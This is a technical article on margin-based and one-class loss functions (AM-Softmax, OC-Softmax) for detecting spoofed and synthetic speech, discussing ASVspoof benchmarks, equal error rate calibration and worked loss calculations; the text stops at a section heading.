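# Margin and feature-norm losses for separating genuine from synthetic speech

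## The detection task and why the two classes are treated differently

Margin losses and feature-norm losses are used to train neural networks to tell recordings of human speakers from synthetic speech. Such a network turns each recording into a vector, and training arranges these vectors by minimising a quantity called the loss. A margin loss acts on the vector's direction and requires a set separation between genuine and synthetic recordings. A feature-norm loss acts on the vector's length, and a related family of losses acts on its distance from a reference point. Many of these losses gather genuine recordings into a small region and keep synthetic ones out of it, without specifying where outside it the synthetic ones should go.

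The need for such detectors arose with automatic speaker verification, which checks a person's claimed identity from their voice. An attacker can deceive a verification system with text-to-speech, which generates speech from text, or with voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's. Researchers call speech made in either way *spoofed* when it is passed off as genuine, and they call a genuine recording of a human voice *bona fide*. A *countermeasure* is a system that scores how likely a recording is to be bona fide. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) explains that "countermeasure" implies an attempt to deceive an automated system and "deepfake detector" an attempt to deceive a human listener, but that the technology is essentially the same.

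### From waveform to decision

A countermeasure begins with a front-end, which converts the waveform into a sequence of feature vectors, one for each short slice of time. Some front-ends apply a fixed formula. For example, *One-class Learning Towards Synthetic Voice Spoofing Detection* (Zhang, Jiang and Duan, 2020) uses 60 cepstral coefficients, a compact description of the spectrum, computed over 20-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds. Newer systems mostly use a self-supervised front-end, a large speech model pre-trained on unlabelled audio.

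A second network processes the sequence and pools it over time into a single vector, the *embedding*, which has 256 components in the system of Zhang and colleagues. The countermeasure then reduces the embedding to one number, the score. The score may be the cosine of the angle between the embedding and a reference vector for bona fide speech, or the difference between the network's outputs for the two classes. The system accepts the recording as bona fide if the score reaches a threshold and rejects it otherwise.

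Four networks recur in the experiments:

- **ResNet** is a convolutional network with shortcut connections around its layers; in anti-spoofing it usually reads spectral features.
- **AASIST** is a graph-attention network that can take the raw waveform, and that many later systems place behind a self-supervised front-end.
- **XLS-R** is a self-supervised model pre-trained on speech in many languages; the version common in this field has about 300 million parameters.
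- **WavLM** is another self-supervised speech model, which fills the same role as XLS-R.

### The equal error rate

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. Write $s_j$ for the score of recording $j$, with higher scores meaning "more likely bona fide", and $\tau$ for the threshold. The false rejection rate is the share of bona fide recordings below the threshold, and the false acceptance rate is the share of spoofed recordings at or above it:

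$$\mathrm{FRR}(\tau)=\frac{\#\{\text{bona fide } j: s_j<\tau\}}{N_{\text{bona fide}}},\qquad \mathrm{FAR}(\tau)=\frac{\#\{\text{spoofed } j: s_j\ge\tau\}}{N_{\text{spoofed}}}$$

Raising the threshold increases false rejections and reduces false acceptances. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. With a finite test set they may never be exactly equal, so *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) uses the threshold where they are closest and averages them.

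Suppose ten bona fide recordings score 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.77, 0.75, 0.72, 0.60 and 0.40. Of ten spoofed recordings, one scores 0.55 and the rest 0.35 or less. A threshold of 0.5 wrongly rejects one bona fide recording and wrongly accepts one spoofed recording, so the EER is 10%. Now suppose a different microphone lowers all twenty scores by 0.3. The recordings keep the same order, and a threshold of 0.2 still gives an EER of 10%. But a system already in service with its threshold at 0.5 would reject five of the ten bona fide recordings.

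The EER therefore measures how well the scores rank the recordings, at a threshold that the evaluator picks using the true labels. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, prove that no strictly increasing transformation of the scores can change the EER. For each threshold on the transformed scores, some threshold on the original scores accepts exactly the same recordings, so the attainable pairs of error rates are identical. As a result, a loss that widens the gap between two groups of scores without reordering any recordings does not improve the EER.

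A threshold set on one dataset can perform poorly on another. Zhou and Wang tested a published detector, XLS-R followed by AASIST, that was trained on one benchmark of clean studio speech. Its EER was 0.21% on that benchmark's evaluation recordings and 11.2% on In-the-Wild, a collection of celebrity recordings from the internet. With the threshold carried over from the benchmark, the detector rejected 78.7% of the genuine In-the-Wild speech and accepted only 0.3% of the spoofed speech, although the 11.2% EER alone would suggest a degraded but usable system.

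Changing the attack can cause similar problems. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026) reports false-alarm rates above 70% when a threshold calibrated on one attack is applied to another. Recalibration helps if suitable labelled data exist. In *WeDefense* (2026), a logistic regression fitted to development scores cut one self-supervised detector's decision cost on new attacks from 0.417 to 0.224. Recalibrating without labels is riskier. One correction that Zhou and Wang tried lowered the average of the two error rates on In-the-Wild from 39.5% to 24.4%, but on a test set with 96% spoofed speech it made the detector accept everything.

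### The test sets

Most of the evidence on losses comes from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges with common data. The "logical access" (LA) part of the 2019 edition covers text-to-speech and voice conversion, while replayed recordings are in a separate part. The LA training set holds 2,580 bona fide utterances and 22,800 spoofed ones from six synthesis systems, labelled A01 to A06. The development set uses the same six systems. The evaluation set holds 7,355 bona fide utterances and 63,882 spoofed ones from systems A07 to A19. Zhang and colleagues point out that eleven of these thirteen systems use new algorithms, while A16 and A19 use the algorithms of A04 and A06 with different training data.

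Li, Ahmadiadli and Zhang (2024) report in their survey, *Audio Anti-Spoofing Detection*, that all the 2019 LA audio is clean and comes from a single corpus of English speakers. King cites a finding that bona fide recordings in the 2019 and 2021 sets tend to begin and end with longer silences than spoofed ones. A detector can exploit that difference without learning anything about synthesis.

The 2021 edition supplied new evaluation data but no new training data, so researchers train on 2019 LA and test on 2021. Its LA part passes speech through real telephone systems. Its deepfake (DF) part applies the lossy compression used for media files, such as MP3, and includes speech from more than a hundred synthesis methods. Li and colleagues count 14,869 bona fide and 519,059 spoofed utterances in the DF part. In-the-Wild contains 19,963 genuine and 11,816 spoofed clips of English-speaking celebrities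 and politicians, taken from social networks and video platforms. Unlike the fakes in the other datasets, these were not made for research, and the synthesis methods behind them are unknown.

In 2024, ASVspoof 5 replaced the studio corpus with crowdsourced speech from far more speakers in varied acoustic conditions. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes how contributors also tested their attacks against surrogate detectors. The attack labels restart at A01, with A01 to A08 used for training, A09 to A16 for development and A17 to A32 for evaluation (*Spooftral*, 2026). Some evaluation attacks are adversarial, such as Malafide, which applies a learned filter to remove the traces a detector relies on.

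### How well current detectors do

*Speech DF Arena* (2025) introduced a public leaderboard that evaluates detectors on fourteen test sets, including the five described above. *Leveraging Gradient Reversal Loss and Multitask Learning for Datasets-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (Liang, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) followed that protocol with an XLS-R system trained on twelve corpora, using a margin loss in the final training stage. One variant also learned to recognise which corpus a recording came from, and the other learned to suppress that information. The table lists the system's EERs alongside the accuracy that *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reports for a proprietary detector.

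| Test set | Liang and colleagues, corpus recognised (EER) | Liang and colleagues, corpus suppressed (EER) | *Teffic-Audio* (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 LA | 1.5% | 4.5% | 99.8% |
| ASVspoof 2021 LA | 7.0% | 13.7% | 98.0% |
| ASVspoof 2021 DF | 4.0% | 5.0% | 99.7% |
| In-the-Wild | 4.8% | 3.1% | 98.7% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 14.4% | 13.5% | 98.6% |

High accuracy does not guarantee a low EER. About 97% of the 2021 DF recordings are spoofed, so a program that labelled every recording as spoofed would be about 97% accurate. But the best proprietary systems also have very low EERs. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper about one company's detector, cites leaderboard EERs of 0.38% to 0.79% on ASVspoof 5 for four other commercial products. It also reports that the company's own detector catches fifteen of the sixteen evaluation attacks at least 99.9% of the time.

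Training data account for part of the spread. *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025) reports an EER of 20.45% when only the challenge's own training data were allowed, and 9.36% when outside data and models were allowed too. Outsiders cannot tell whether the attacks in a public test set were new to a proprietary detector, and King warns that openly available test data can leak into the training data of large pre-trained models. Low error rates on ASVspoof 5 show that these products recognise its attacks. Testing whether a particular loss helps with *unseen attacks*, spoofed speech from synthesis methods absent from training, requires experiments with disclosed training data, where errors are still large enough to compare losses.

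### The asymmetry argument

An ordinary two-class detector learns from examples of both classes and places a boundary between them. Zhang and colleagues object that this approach assumes that each class looks much the same in use as it did in training. They think the assumption reasonable for one class and untenable for the other, on two premises:

1. **Bona fide speech in training represents bona fide speech in use.** Human speech production does not change from year to year, so a large training set with diverse speakers can cover the class.
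2. **Spoofed speech in training cannot represent the spoofed speech to come.** Developers keep inventing synthesis methods, and any training set contains only those that already existed.

If both hold, a detector should learn a tight boundary around the bona fide class and treat everything outside it as suspect. It should not learn a compact description of the spoofed class, because that description would fit only the known attacks. This approach is called *one-class learning*. The term is slightly misleading, since most one-class systems for speech still train on spoofed examples to learn what to keep away from the bona fide region. Training with no spoofed examples is called *bona-fide-only training*, and is stricter and rarer.

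The first ASVspoof challenge, in 2015, supports the premise about spoofed speech. The entries detected familiar attacks almost perfectly but did very poorly on one unfamiliar text-to-speech system. King attributes this to detectors having learned low-level processing artefacts of the attacks in training. The premise may not hold fully, though, because a new synthesiser may reuse a component of an old one and leave the same traces.

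The premise about bona fide speech requires a large and varied training set, and the 2,580 clean utterances of 2019 LA hardly provide one. Zhang and colleagues plotted their embeddings in two dimensions and found that bona fide speech occupied the same area in the development and evaluation sets, while the new attacks fell elsewhere, as the argument predicts. But the genuine speech in both sets comes from the same corpus, recorded with one setup, so the plot could not have revealed a shift caused by other microphones, rooms or telephone lines. Zhou and Wang found that nearly all the errors on In-the-Wild were on genuine speech, which is a reason to doubt that the premise holds as widely as the argument requires.

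Even if both premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the network preserves differences between human and synthetic speech that the known attacks do not fully reveal. The detector draws its boundary in the space of embeddings, and an embedding keeps only what was useful in training. A network trained to detect the traces of six synthesisers may find none of them in the output of a seventh and place that recording among the bona fide ones, where even a tight boundary would not exclude it.

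### One-class support vector machines

The earliest one-class countermeasures used a one-class support vector machine (SVM) to fit a boundary to existing features. The method is usually described as finding the smallest sphere that contains the training examples and rejecting whatever lies outside it.

In *A One-Class Classification Approach to Generalised Speaker Verification Spoofing Countermeasures* (2013), Alegre, Amehraye and Evans fitted a one-class SVM to about 8,000 genuine utterances. They treated a plot of each utterance's cepstral features over time as an image and described its texture with a vector of 2,842 numbers, because they expected synthesis to disturb longer-term patterns in speech. For comparison, they trained a two-class SVM on the same genuine speech plus 9,892 utterances of converted voice. The two-class SVM detected converted voice with an EER of 0%, better than the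 one-class methods, but did poorly on two attacks absent from its training data: synthesised speech and artificial signals optimised to fool a verification system. The one-class SVM detected both reliably, though it still depended partly on spoofed data because they used converted voice to tune its settings.

Villalba, Miguel and colleagues (2015), in *Spoofing detection with DNN and one-class SVM for the ASVspoof 2015 challenge*, replaced the hand-designed features with learned ones. They trained a neural network to classify speech, took the activations of a narrow internal layer as the embedding, and fitted a one-class SVM to the embeddings of genuine speech. A system combining this SVM with their other classifiers had an EER below 0.05% on nine of the challenge's ten attack types, but that result can't show how much the SVM contributed.

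Zhang and colleagues saw a weakness in this design. The SVM models only bona fide speech, but its embeddings come from a network trained to separate two classes, and they may have lost information that a one-class boundary needs. They rebuilt the method with a ResNet and measured an EER of 4.44% on the 2019 LA evaluation set, compared with 4.69% for the same kind of network with an ordinary two-class loss and no SVM. Because redrawing the boundary after training helped so little, they changed the training loss instead, giving each class its own margin in a loss they named OC-Softmax.

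## Softmax losses with the same margin for both classes

OC-Softmax modifies AM-Softmax, which modifies softmax cross-entropy, the ordinary two-class loss. Nearly all angular losses in anti-spoofing derive from softmax cross-entropy.

### Two-class softmax cross-entropy

The last layer of a two-class network holds one weight vector for each class. Write $x$ for a recording's embedding, $w_{\text{true}}$ for the weight vector of its true class and $w_{\text{other}}$ for the weight vector of the other class. The network's output for a class is the dot product of that class's weight vector with the embedding. Softmax turns the two outputs into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by their sum. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability for the true class:

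$$L=-\log\frac{e^{w_{\text{true}}\cdot x}}{e^{w_{\text{true}}\cdot x}+e^{w_{\text{other}}\cdot x}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by its numerator gives a simpler form:

$$L=\log\left(1+e^{(w_{\text{other}}-w_{\text{true}})\cdot x}\right)$$

The loss therefore depends only on the difference between the two outputs, the true class's minus the other's. A difference of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, a difference of 0 gives 0.69, and a difference of −2 gives 2.13.

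If $p$ is the probability of the true class, the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding is $-(1-p)(w_{\text{true}}-w_{\text{other}})$. Training thus pushes bona fide embeddings along the bona fide weight vector minus the spoofed one, and spoofed embeddings in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two classes tend to converge around these opposite directions.

However, softmax does little to make either class compact. The part of an embedding perpendicular to the difference vector doesn't affect the loss, so two bona fide recordings can have the same low loss and still point in quite different directions. The gradient also shrinks as $p$ approaches 1, so training hardly tightens a class that the network already classifies well.

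### Fixing the lengths and adding a margin

A dot product is the product of two lengths and a cosine, $w\cdot x=\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos\theta$, so the network can lower the loss on a correctly classified recording just by lengthening the recording's embedding. This was a problem in face recognition, where systems usually compare two faces by cosine alone. In January 2018 two groups published the same remedy. *CosFace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) calls it the large margin cosine loss, and *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) calls it AM-Softmax. Anti-spoofing papers use both names.

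The first step is to divide every weight vector and every embedding by its own length, so that the output for each class is a cosine between −1 and 1. That range is too narrow for softmax. Even a perfect embedding, with a cosine of 1 to its own class and −1 to the other, would still have a loss of 0.13. Both groups therefore multiply the cosines by a scale factor $\alpha$. *CosFace* derives a lower bound on it from the number of classes $C$ and the probability $P$ wanted for an embedding that coincides with its class's weight vector:

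$$\alpha\ge\frac{C-1}{C}\log\frac{(C-1)P}{1-P}$$

For $P=0.99$ the bound is 2.3 with two classes and 13.9 with the 10,575 identities in one of the paper's training sets. In practice researchers choose much larger values. *CosFace* uses 64, *Additive Margin Softmax* uses 30, and Zhang and colleagues use 20 in their anti-spoofing experiments.

The second step is to subtract a margin $m$ from the cosine for the true class. In the two-class case this gives

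$$L_{\text{AM}}=\log\left(1+e^{\alpha\left(m-(\cos\theta_{\text{true}}-\cos\theta_{\text{other}})\right)}\right)$$

where the angles are those between the embedding and the two weight vectors. The exponent is zero when the lead in cosine equals $m$. Below that the loss grows almost in proportion to the shortfall, and above it the loss quickly becomes negligible. Once there is a margin, fixing the length of the embedding matters more. As *CosFace* points out, a network with free lengths could reduce the loss on a recording that falls short of the margin by shrinking its embedding, without improving the angle at all.

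*Unified Hypersphere Embedding for Speaker Recognition* (Hajibabaei and Dai, 2018) describes subtracting a constant from the true class's output as requiring that class to be more probable than the other by a fixed factor. In AM-Softmax the constant is $\alpha m$. With $\alpha=20$ and $m=0.9$, it is 18, and the factor is $e^{18}$, or about 66 million.

$L_{\text{AM}}$ is positive even for examples beyond the margin, where a support vector machine's loss is zero. Li, Nai and Wang (2021) argue in *Real Additive Margin Softmax for Speaker Verification* that AM-Softmax therefore does not implement true max-margin training. They put a real margin function into the softmax and report consistently better results on three speaker-verification test sets.

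There are three common ways to insert a margin, each of which replaces $\cos\theta_{\text{true}}$ with something smaller:

- **A-Softmax** multiplies the angle, giving $\cos(m\theta_{\text{true}})$.
- **AM-Softmax** subtracts from the cosine, giving $\cos\theta_{\text{true}}-m$.
- **AAM-Softmax**, also called ArcFace, adds to the angle, giving $\cos(\theta_{\text{true}}+m)$.

Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, combine all three margins in one expression, $\cos(m_1\theta+m_2)-m_3$. The multiplicative margin is the most awkward to train with. It shrinks as the angle shrinks, and because $\cos(m\theta)$ starts rising again at larger angles, A-Softmax needs a piecewise function to keep the loss monotonic. An additive angular margin gives the same angular gap everywhere, while an additive cosine margin gives a varying gap but takes less computation because it needs no arccosine. *Additive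 Margin Softmax* describes the angular margin as conceptually better but uses the cosine margin because it takes less computation.

### A worked example

Zhang and colleagues used $\alpha=20$ and $m=0.9$. Suppose that the two weight vectors point in exactly opposite directions. The cosine to the other class is then $-\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle to the true class's vector, and the condition for meeting the margin becomes

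$$2\cos\theta>0.9,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\cos\theta>0.45\quad\text{and}\quad\theta<63.3^\circ$$

A recording at 60 degrees has a lead of 1.0 and a loss of 0.13. At 70 degrees the lead is 0.68 and the loss is 4.3, although the recording is still well inside its own half of the space. Without the margin, the loss at 70 degrees would be about one millionth. With the margin, training therefore continues to pull recordings closer to the centre of their class even when they are already on the correct side.

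A limit of 63 degrees confines each class to a tiny part of the sphere, because these embeddings have 256 components, and in so many dimensions nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to any given one. The cosine between a random direction and a fixed vector has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 0.0625, so the cosine of 0.45 at the 63-degree limit is more than seven standard deviations from zero.

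Nothing in the formula forces the weight vectors to be opposite, although training pushes them apart. If the angle between them is $\varphi$, their difference has length $2\sin(\varphi/2)$, which is also the largest lead any embedding can have. An embedding reaches this lead when it points along the difference vector. If $\psi$ is its angle to that vector, the condition is

$$\cos\psi>\frac{m}{2\sin(\varphi/2)}$$

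| Angle between the weight vectors | Largest possible lead | Permitted angle from the difference vector ($m=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| 180° | 2.00 | 63.3° |
| 120° | 1.73 | 58.7° |
| 90° | 1.41 | 50.5° |
| 60° | 1.00 | 25.8° |
| below 53.5° | below 0.90 | none |

When the weight vectors are less than 84 degrees apart, even an embedding that coincides with its own class's weight vector does not satisfy the margin. It has to move beyond that vector, away from the other class. The permitted regions of the two classes are always the same size because AM-Softmax applies the same margin to bona fide and spoofed speech.

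### Why margins came from face and speaker recognition

Face and speaker recognition systems must deal with people who were absent from training. Researchers train a network to tell apart thousands of known people, discard the last layer, and compare new people by their embeddings. This works only if embeddings of the same person lie close together and those of different people lie far apart, which plain softmax does not ensure. In *Margin Matters*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2019) attribute the weaker performance of softmax embeddings on unseen speakers to this shortcoming. They trained the same network on 7,325 speakers with four losses and measured EERs on the VoxCeleb1 test set of 3.27% for softmax, 2.43% for A-Softmax, 2.26% for AM-Softmax and 2.24% for AAM-Softmax. All three margin losses improved on softmax by much more than they differed from one another.

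Anti-spoofing researchers hoped that the same compactness would help with unseen attacks. Wang and Hansen (2022) make this argument explicitly in *Audio Anti-spoofing Using a Simple Attention Module and Joint Optimization*, citing *Margin Matters*. But the analogy is imperfect, because a new speaker is a new class, while a new attack is an unfamiliar member of an existing class. A network that has learned to separate thousands of voices has had to represent many different properties of speech. Separating two classes requires only one direction in the embedding space, so training does much less to make the network represent properties that might reveal an unseen synthesiser.

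The largest possible margin also shrinks as the number of classes grows, because the weight vectors cannot be spread as far apart. *CosFace* shows that if every embedding coincides with its class's weight vector, the largest margin that all classes can satisfy is $C/(C-1)$, provided the embedding has at least $C-1$ components. This limit is 2 for two classes and about 1 for thousands, or lower still when the classes far outnumber the components.

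Training becomes difficult at margins well below the ceiling. With 10,575 identities, the *CosFace* network stopped improving at a margin of 0.35 and failed to converge above 0.45. *Additive Margin Softmax*, which used the same face dataset with a smaller network and a lower scale factor, still converged at 0.5 but gave its best results at 0.35 to 0.4. A margin of 0.9 would be unworkable with that many identities, but it is less than half the ceiling for two classes. Margins tuned on faces or speakers therefore cannot simply be reused for two-class training.

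### The objection to compacting known attacks

AM-Softmax gathers spoofed speech as tightly as bona fide speech, which it should not do according to the asymmetry argument. Zhang and colleagues object that a network trained with this loss may therefore overfit to the known attacks. The network would overfit if it learned a separate set of traces for each of the six spoofing systems in the training data.

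The same pressure could also have the opposite effect. A network can group speech from six synthesisers together by finding a property they share, and a shared property is more likely to recur in a seventh synthesiser than one specific to a single synthesiser. The loss is equally low in both cases, so only tests on new attacks can show which has happened.

The experiments of Zhang and colleagues point both ways. On the development set, which contains only known attacks, AM-Softmax was slightly worse than plain softmax, with an EER of 0.43% against 0.35%. On the evaluation set it was better, with 3.26% against 4.69%, so giving both classes a margin did not harm detection of new attacks overall. The individual attacks varied widely:

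| Attack in the evaluation set | Softmax EER | AM-Softmax EER |
|---|---|---|
| A14 | 4.98% | 0.51% |
| A15 | 5.43% | 0.69% |
| A17 | 23.48% | 13.45% |
| A18 | 0.20% | 4.27% |

The result for A18 is the kind of failure we would expect if the objection is right, while the results for A14 and A15 suggest that the network learned to detect something the attacks have in common. The objection therefore justifies looking for a better loss than AM-Softmax, as Zhang and colleagues did with OC-Softmax, but not returning to plain softmax.

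### Variants from 2022 to 2024

Later researchers adjusted the margin in several ways, but their results are now of historical interest. All of them come from ASVspoof 2019 LA, with networks trained from scratch on its small training set. Self-supervised front-ends have since reduced error rates on that benchmark to a few tenths of a percent.

Wang and Hansen changed the additive angular margin in two ways. They gave each class its own margin, and they multiplied the loss for each class by a weight $c$, because the training set has about nine spoofed recordings for every bona fide one:

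$$L=-c_y\log\frac{e^{\alpha\cos(\theta_{\text{true}}+m_y)}}{e^{\alpha\cos(\theta_{\text{true}}+m_y)}+e^{\alpha\cos\theta_{\text{other}}}}$$

Here $y$ is the true class. The class weights were 0.9 for bona fide speech and 0.1 for spoofed speech, and the scale factor was 32. The printed formula puts the class weight inside the logarithm, where it would only add a constant and not affect training, so the code presumably puts it outside, as in weighted cross-entropy. The margins were 0.9 radians for bona fide speech and 0.2 for spoofed speech, according to the labels in a longer version of the work, *Toward Improving Synthetic Audio Spoofing Detection Robustness via Meta-learning and Disentangled Training* (Wang and Hansen, 2024). If the two weight vectors point in opposite directions, bona fide embeddings must come within 64 degrees of their vector, and spoofed ones only within 84 degrees of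 theirs. The smaller margin lets spoofed embeddings spread out more, but training still pulls every attack towards the spoofed class's weight vector.

They also added a meta-learning term, which imitates the arrival of a new attack during training. Each batch holds two recordings from each of the six known attacks and four bona fide recordings. The procedure has three steps:

1. Pick one attack at random and put its two recordings in a query set, together with two of the bona fide recordings. The other twelve recordings form the support set.
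2. Pair every query recording with every support recording, which makes 48 pairs, and feed the two embeddings of each pair to a small second network that outputs a similarity score.
3. Penalise the squared difference between that score and its target, which is 1 if both recordings are bona fide or both are spoofed, and 0 otherwise.

The network still trains on the held-out attack, because the main loss covers every recording in the batch and the same attack appears in the support set of other batches. But the term rewards the network for treating one attack as similar to five others.

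With weighted cross-entropy, the system had an EER of 1.41%. The weighted angular margin lowered it to 1.29%, and the meta-learning term lowered it further to 0.99%. In the 2024 version, adding spoofed recordings with small adversarial perturbations to the training data lowered it to 0.87%. The gain from the margin loss alone is tiny, at 0.12 percentage points, or about nine of the 7,355 bona fide recordings in the evaluation set. Each figure is the best of three runs with different random seeds, and Wang and Hansen cite a finding that the seed can change results substantially. The meta-learning gain is larger, and it complicates the objection to compactness because a term that makes different attacks look alike improved detection of new ones.

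*Synthetic Voice Spoofing Detection based on Feature Pyramid Conformer* (Gong and Chen, 2023) keeps the same margin for both classes but makes it random. Gong and Chen argue that a fixed margin is unrealistic for data with many speakers and attacks. Their loss, Elastic Margin Softmax, is AM-Softmax with a new margin for every recording at every training step, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.0125. The network was a Conformer, which combines convolution with self-attention, and its input was the same kind of spectral features that Zhang and colleagues used. Replacing ordinary AM-Softmax with the elastic margin lowered the EER from 2.08% to 1.65%, and from 2.29% to 1.84% in a simpler version of the network.

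These gains are surprisingly large for so small a change. With opposite weight vectors, about 95% of the random margins put the permitted angle between 62.4 and 64.1 degrees. Averaged over the random draws, the elastic loss exceeds the fixed one by less than 0.01 at any angle, so any real benefit would have to come from the noise it adds to training. The draws also do not depend on the speaker or the attack, so they do not adapt the margin to the variety that motivated them. Gong and Chen report one figure per configuration, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the random seed.

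Changes elsewhere in the system had effects at least as large. When Gong and Chen used only the output of the last Conformer block instead of combining all blocks, the EER with the elastic margin rose from 1.65% to 2.76%. The survey by Li and colleagues lists a 2021 system that reached 1.14% with ordinary AM-Softmax and no data augmentation, using a ResNet whose input was limited to frequencies below 4 kHz. It also lists a graph-attention network from the same year that reached 1.06% with plain cross-entropy and no margin.

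## A separate margin for each class: OC-Softmax

OC-Softmax keeps the normalised vectors and the scale factor of AM-Softmax but removes the weight vector for spoofed speech. The remaining weight vector, $w$, is the centre of the bona fide class. The loss applies a different margin for each class to the cosine between the embedding and $w$.

### The formula

Write $\hat w$ and $\hat x$ for the centre and the embedding after division by their lengths, and let $y$ be 0 for a bona fide recording and 1 for a spoofed one. Zhang and colleagues define the loss for one recording as

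$$L_{\text{OC}}=\log\left(1+e^{\alpha\,(m_y-\hat w\cdot\hat x)(-1)^y}\right)$$

where $m_0$ is the bona fide margin, $m_1$ is the spoof margin, and $m_0>m_1$. The factor $(-1)^y$ reverses the sign of the exponent for spoofed speech. With $s=\hat w\cdot\hat x=\cos\theta$, the formula therefore stands for two losses:

$$L_{\text{bona fide}}=\log\left(1+e^{\alpha(m_0-s)}\right),\qquad L_{\text{spoofed}}=\log\left(1+e^{\alpha(s-m_1)}\right)$$

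The loss is low for a bona fide recording whose cosine is above $m_0$ and for a spoofed one whose cosine is below $m_1$. Zhang and colleagues set $m_0=0.9$, $m_1=0.2$ and $\alpha=20$. With these margins, training pulls bona fide speech to within about 26 degrees ($\arccos 0.9$) of the centre and pushes spoofed speech to about 78 degrees ($\arccos 0.2$) or more from it.

AM-Softmax is a special case of this formula if its two weight vectors point in opposite directions. The lead in cosine for a bona fide recording is then $2s$, and the exponent $\alpha(m-2s)$ equals $2\alpha(m/2-s)$. For a spoofed recording, the exponent is $2\alpha(s+m/2)$. AM-Softmax with $\alpha=20$ and $m=0.9$ is thus OC-Softmax with a scale factor of 40 and margins of 0.45 and −0.45. These margins allow bona fide speech up to 63 degrees from the centre but require spoofed speech to be at least 117 degrees away, in a cone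 around the opposite pole. A spoofed recording at 90 degrees has a loss of 18 under AM-Softmax and 0.02 under OC-Softmax.

In 256 dimensions, the region for spoofed speech covers almost the whole sphere. A cosine of 0.2 is 3.2 standard deviations above the average for a random direction, so more than 99.9% of directions satisfy the spoof margin. Fewer than one direction in $10^{90}$ lies within 26 degrees of the centre. The detector would almost certainly reject an unseen attack that the network mapped to a random direction, but a trained network does not map recordings randomly, so real attacks can still land near the centre.

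### The loss at different angles

The table gives the loss with the published settings, and the slope, meaning how fast the loss changes as the cosine changes.

| Cosine to the centre | Angle | Loss if bona fide | Slope if bona fide | Loss if spoofed | Slope if spoofed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 5.4 | 15.0 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.69 | 10 | 14.0 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 60° | 8.0 | 20 | 6.0 | 20 |
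| 0.20 | 78° | 14.0 | 20 | 0.69 | 10 |
| 0.00 | 90° | 18.0 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| −0.50 | 120° | 28.0 | 20 | below 0.00001 | 0.00002 |

For example, a bona fide recording at a cosine of 0.95 has an exponent of $20(0.9-0.95)=-1$ and a loss of $\log(1+e^{-1})=0.31$. At a cosine of 0.5, the exponent is 8 and the loss is almost exactly 8. For a spoofed recording at 0.5, the exponent is $20(0.5-0.2)=6$.

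The loss for a recording exactly at its margin is 0.69, and its slope there is half the maximum, so training continues to move recordings that have just met their margin. Even a bona fide embedding that coincides with the centre has a loss of 0.13.

### The gradient

Differentiating with respect to the embedding before normalisation gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{bona fide}}}{\partial x}=-\alpha\,\sigma\big(\alpha(m_0-s)\big)\,\frac{\hat w-s\hat x}{\lVert x\rVert},\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{spoofed}}}{\partial x}=\alpha\,\sigma\big(\alpha(s-m_1)\big)\,\frac{\hat w-s\hat x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

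where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The vector $\hat w-s\hat x$ is the part of the centre's direction that is perpendicular to the embedding. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it turns bona fide embeddings towards the centre and spoofed ones away from it. Because the gradient has no component along the embedding, the loss controls only direction and leaves the length free.

For spoofed speech, $\sigma(\alpha(s-m_1))$ is close to 1 inside the margin and falls rapidly outside it. It is 0.018 at 90 degrees from the centre and less than one millionth at 120 degrees. Once training has pushed a known attack well past its margin, the loss has almost no further effect on it. Two attacks can point in very different directions, both perpendicular to the centre, and have the same negligible loss. AM-Softmax would still move both towards the spoofed class's weight vector.

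OC-Softmax therefore pushes known attacks away from genuine speech without pulling them together, in line with the asymmetry argument. However, the formula has no term that spreads the attacks apart either, so the network may still place all six training attacks together if it learns a property they share.

The length of $\hat w-s\hat x$ is $\sin\theta$, so the gradient is weaker for the worst mistakes. For embeddings of equal length, the gradient is a fifth as large for a spoofed recording 10 degrees from the centre as for one at 60 degrees, although the first recording's loss is more than twice as large.

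Training also moves the centre toward bona fide recordings and away from spoofed recordings that have not cleared their margin. Later systems choose the centre differently or use several centres.

### Why a one-class loss needs spoofed examples

Despite its name, OC-Softmax uses both labels. *Empirical Channel CM*, Zhang's code for a follow-up study, splits each batch by label. It computes 0.9 minus the cosine for bona fide recordings and the cosine minus the spoof margin for spoofed ones, then averages the resulting losses.

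OC-Softmax takes its name from a broad definition of one-class classification, which Zhang and colleagues quote in their conference slides. The training data must represent the target class well, but examples of the other class may be absent, very few or unrepresentative. The 2019 LA data fit this definition because their spoofed speech is plentiful but unrepresentative. *SAMO* (2022), which extends OC-Softmax to several centres, says one-class learning goes beyond one-class classification because it trains the embedding and the classifier together.

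This loss needs spoofed examples. Without them, only the bona fide term would remain, and the network could minimise it by giving every recording the same embedding, equal to the centre. The loss would be at its minimum of 0.13, but the detector couldn't separate genuine from spoofed speech because every recording would get the same score. This failure is called *collapse*. *One-class knowledge distillation for spoofing speech detection* (2023) describes training on bona fide speech alone as challenging, and uses a second network, the teacher, to guide it.

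### The band between the margins

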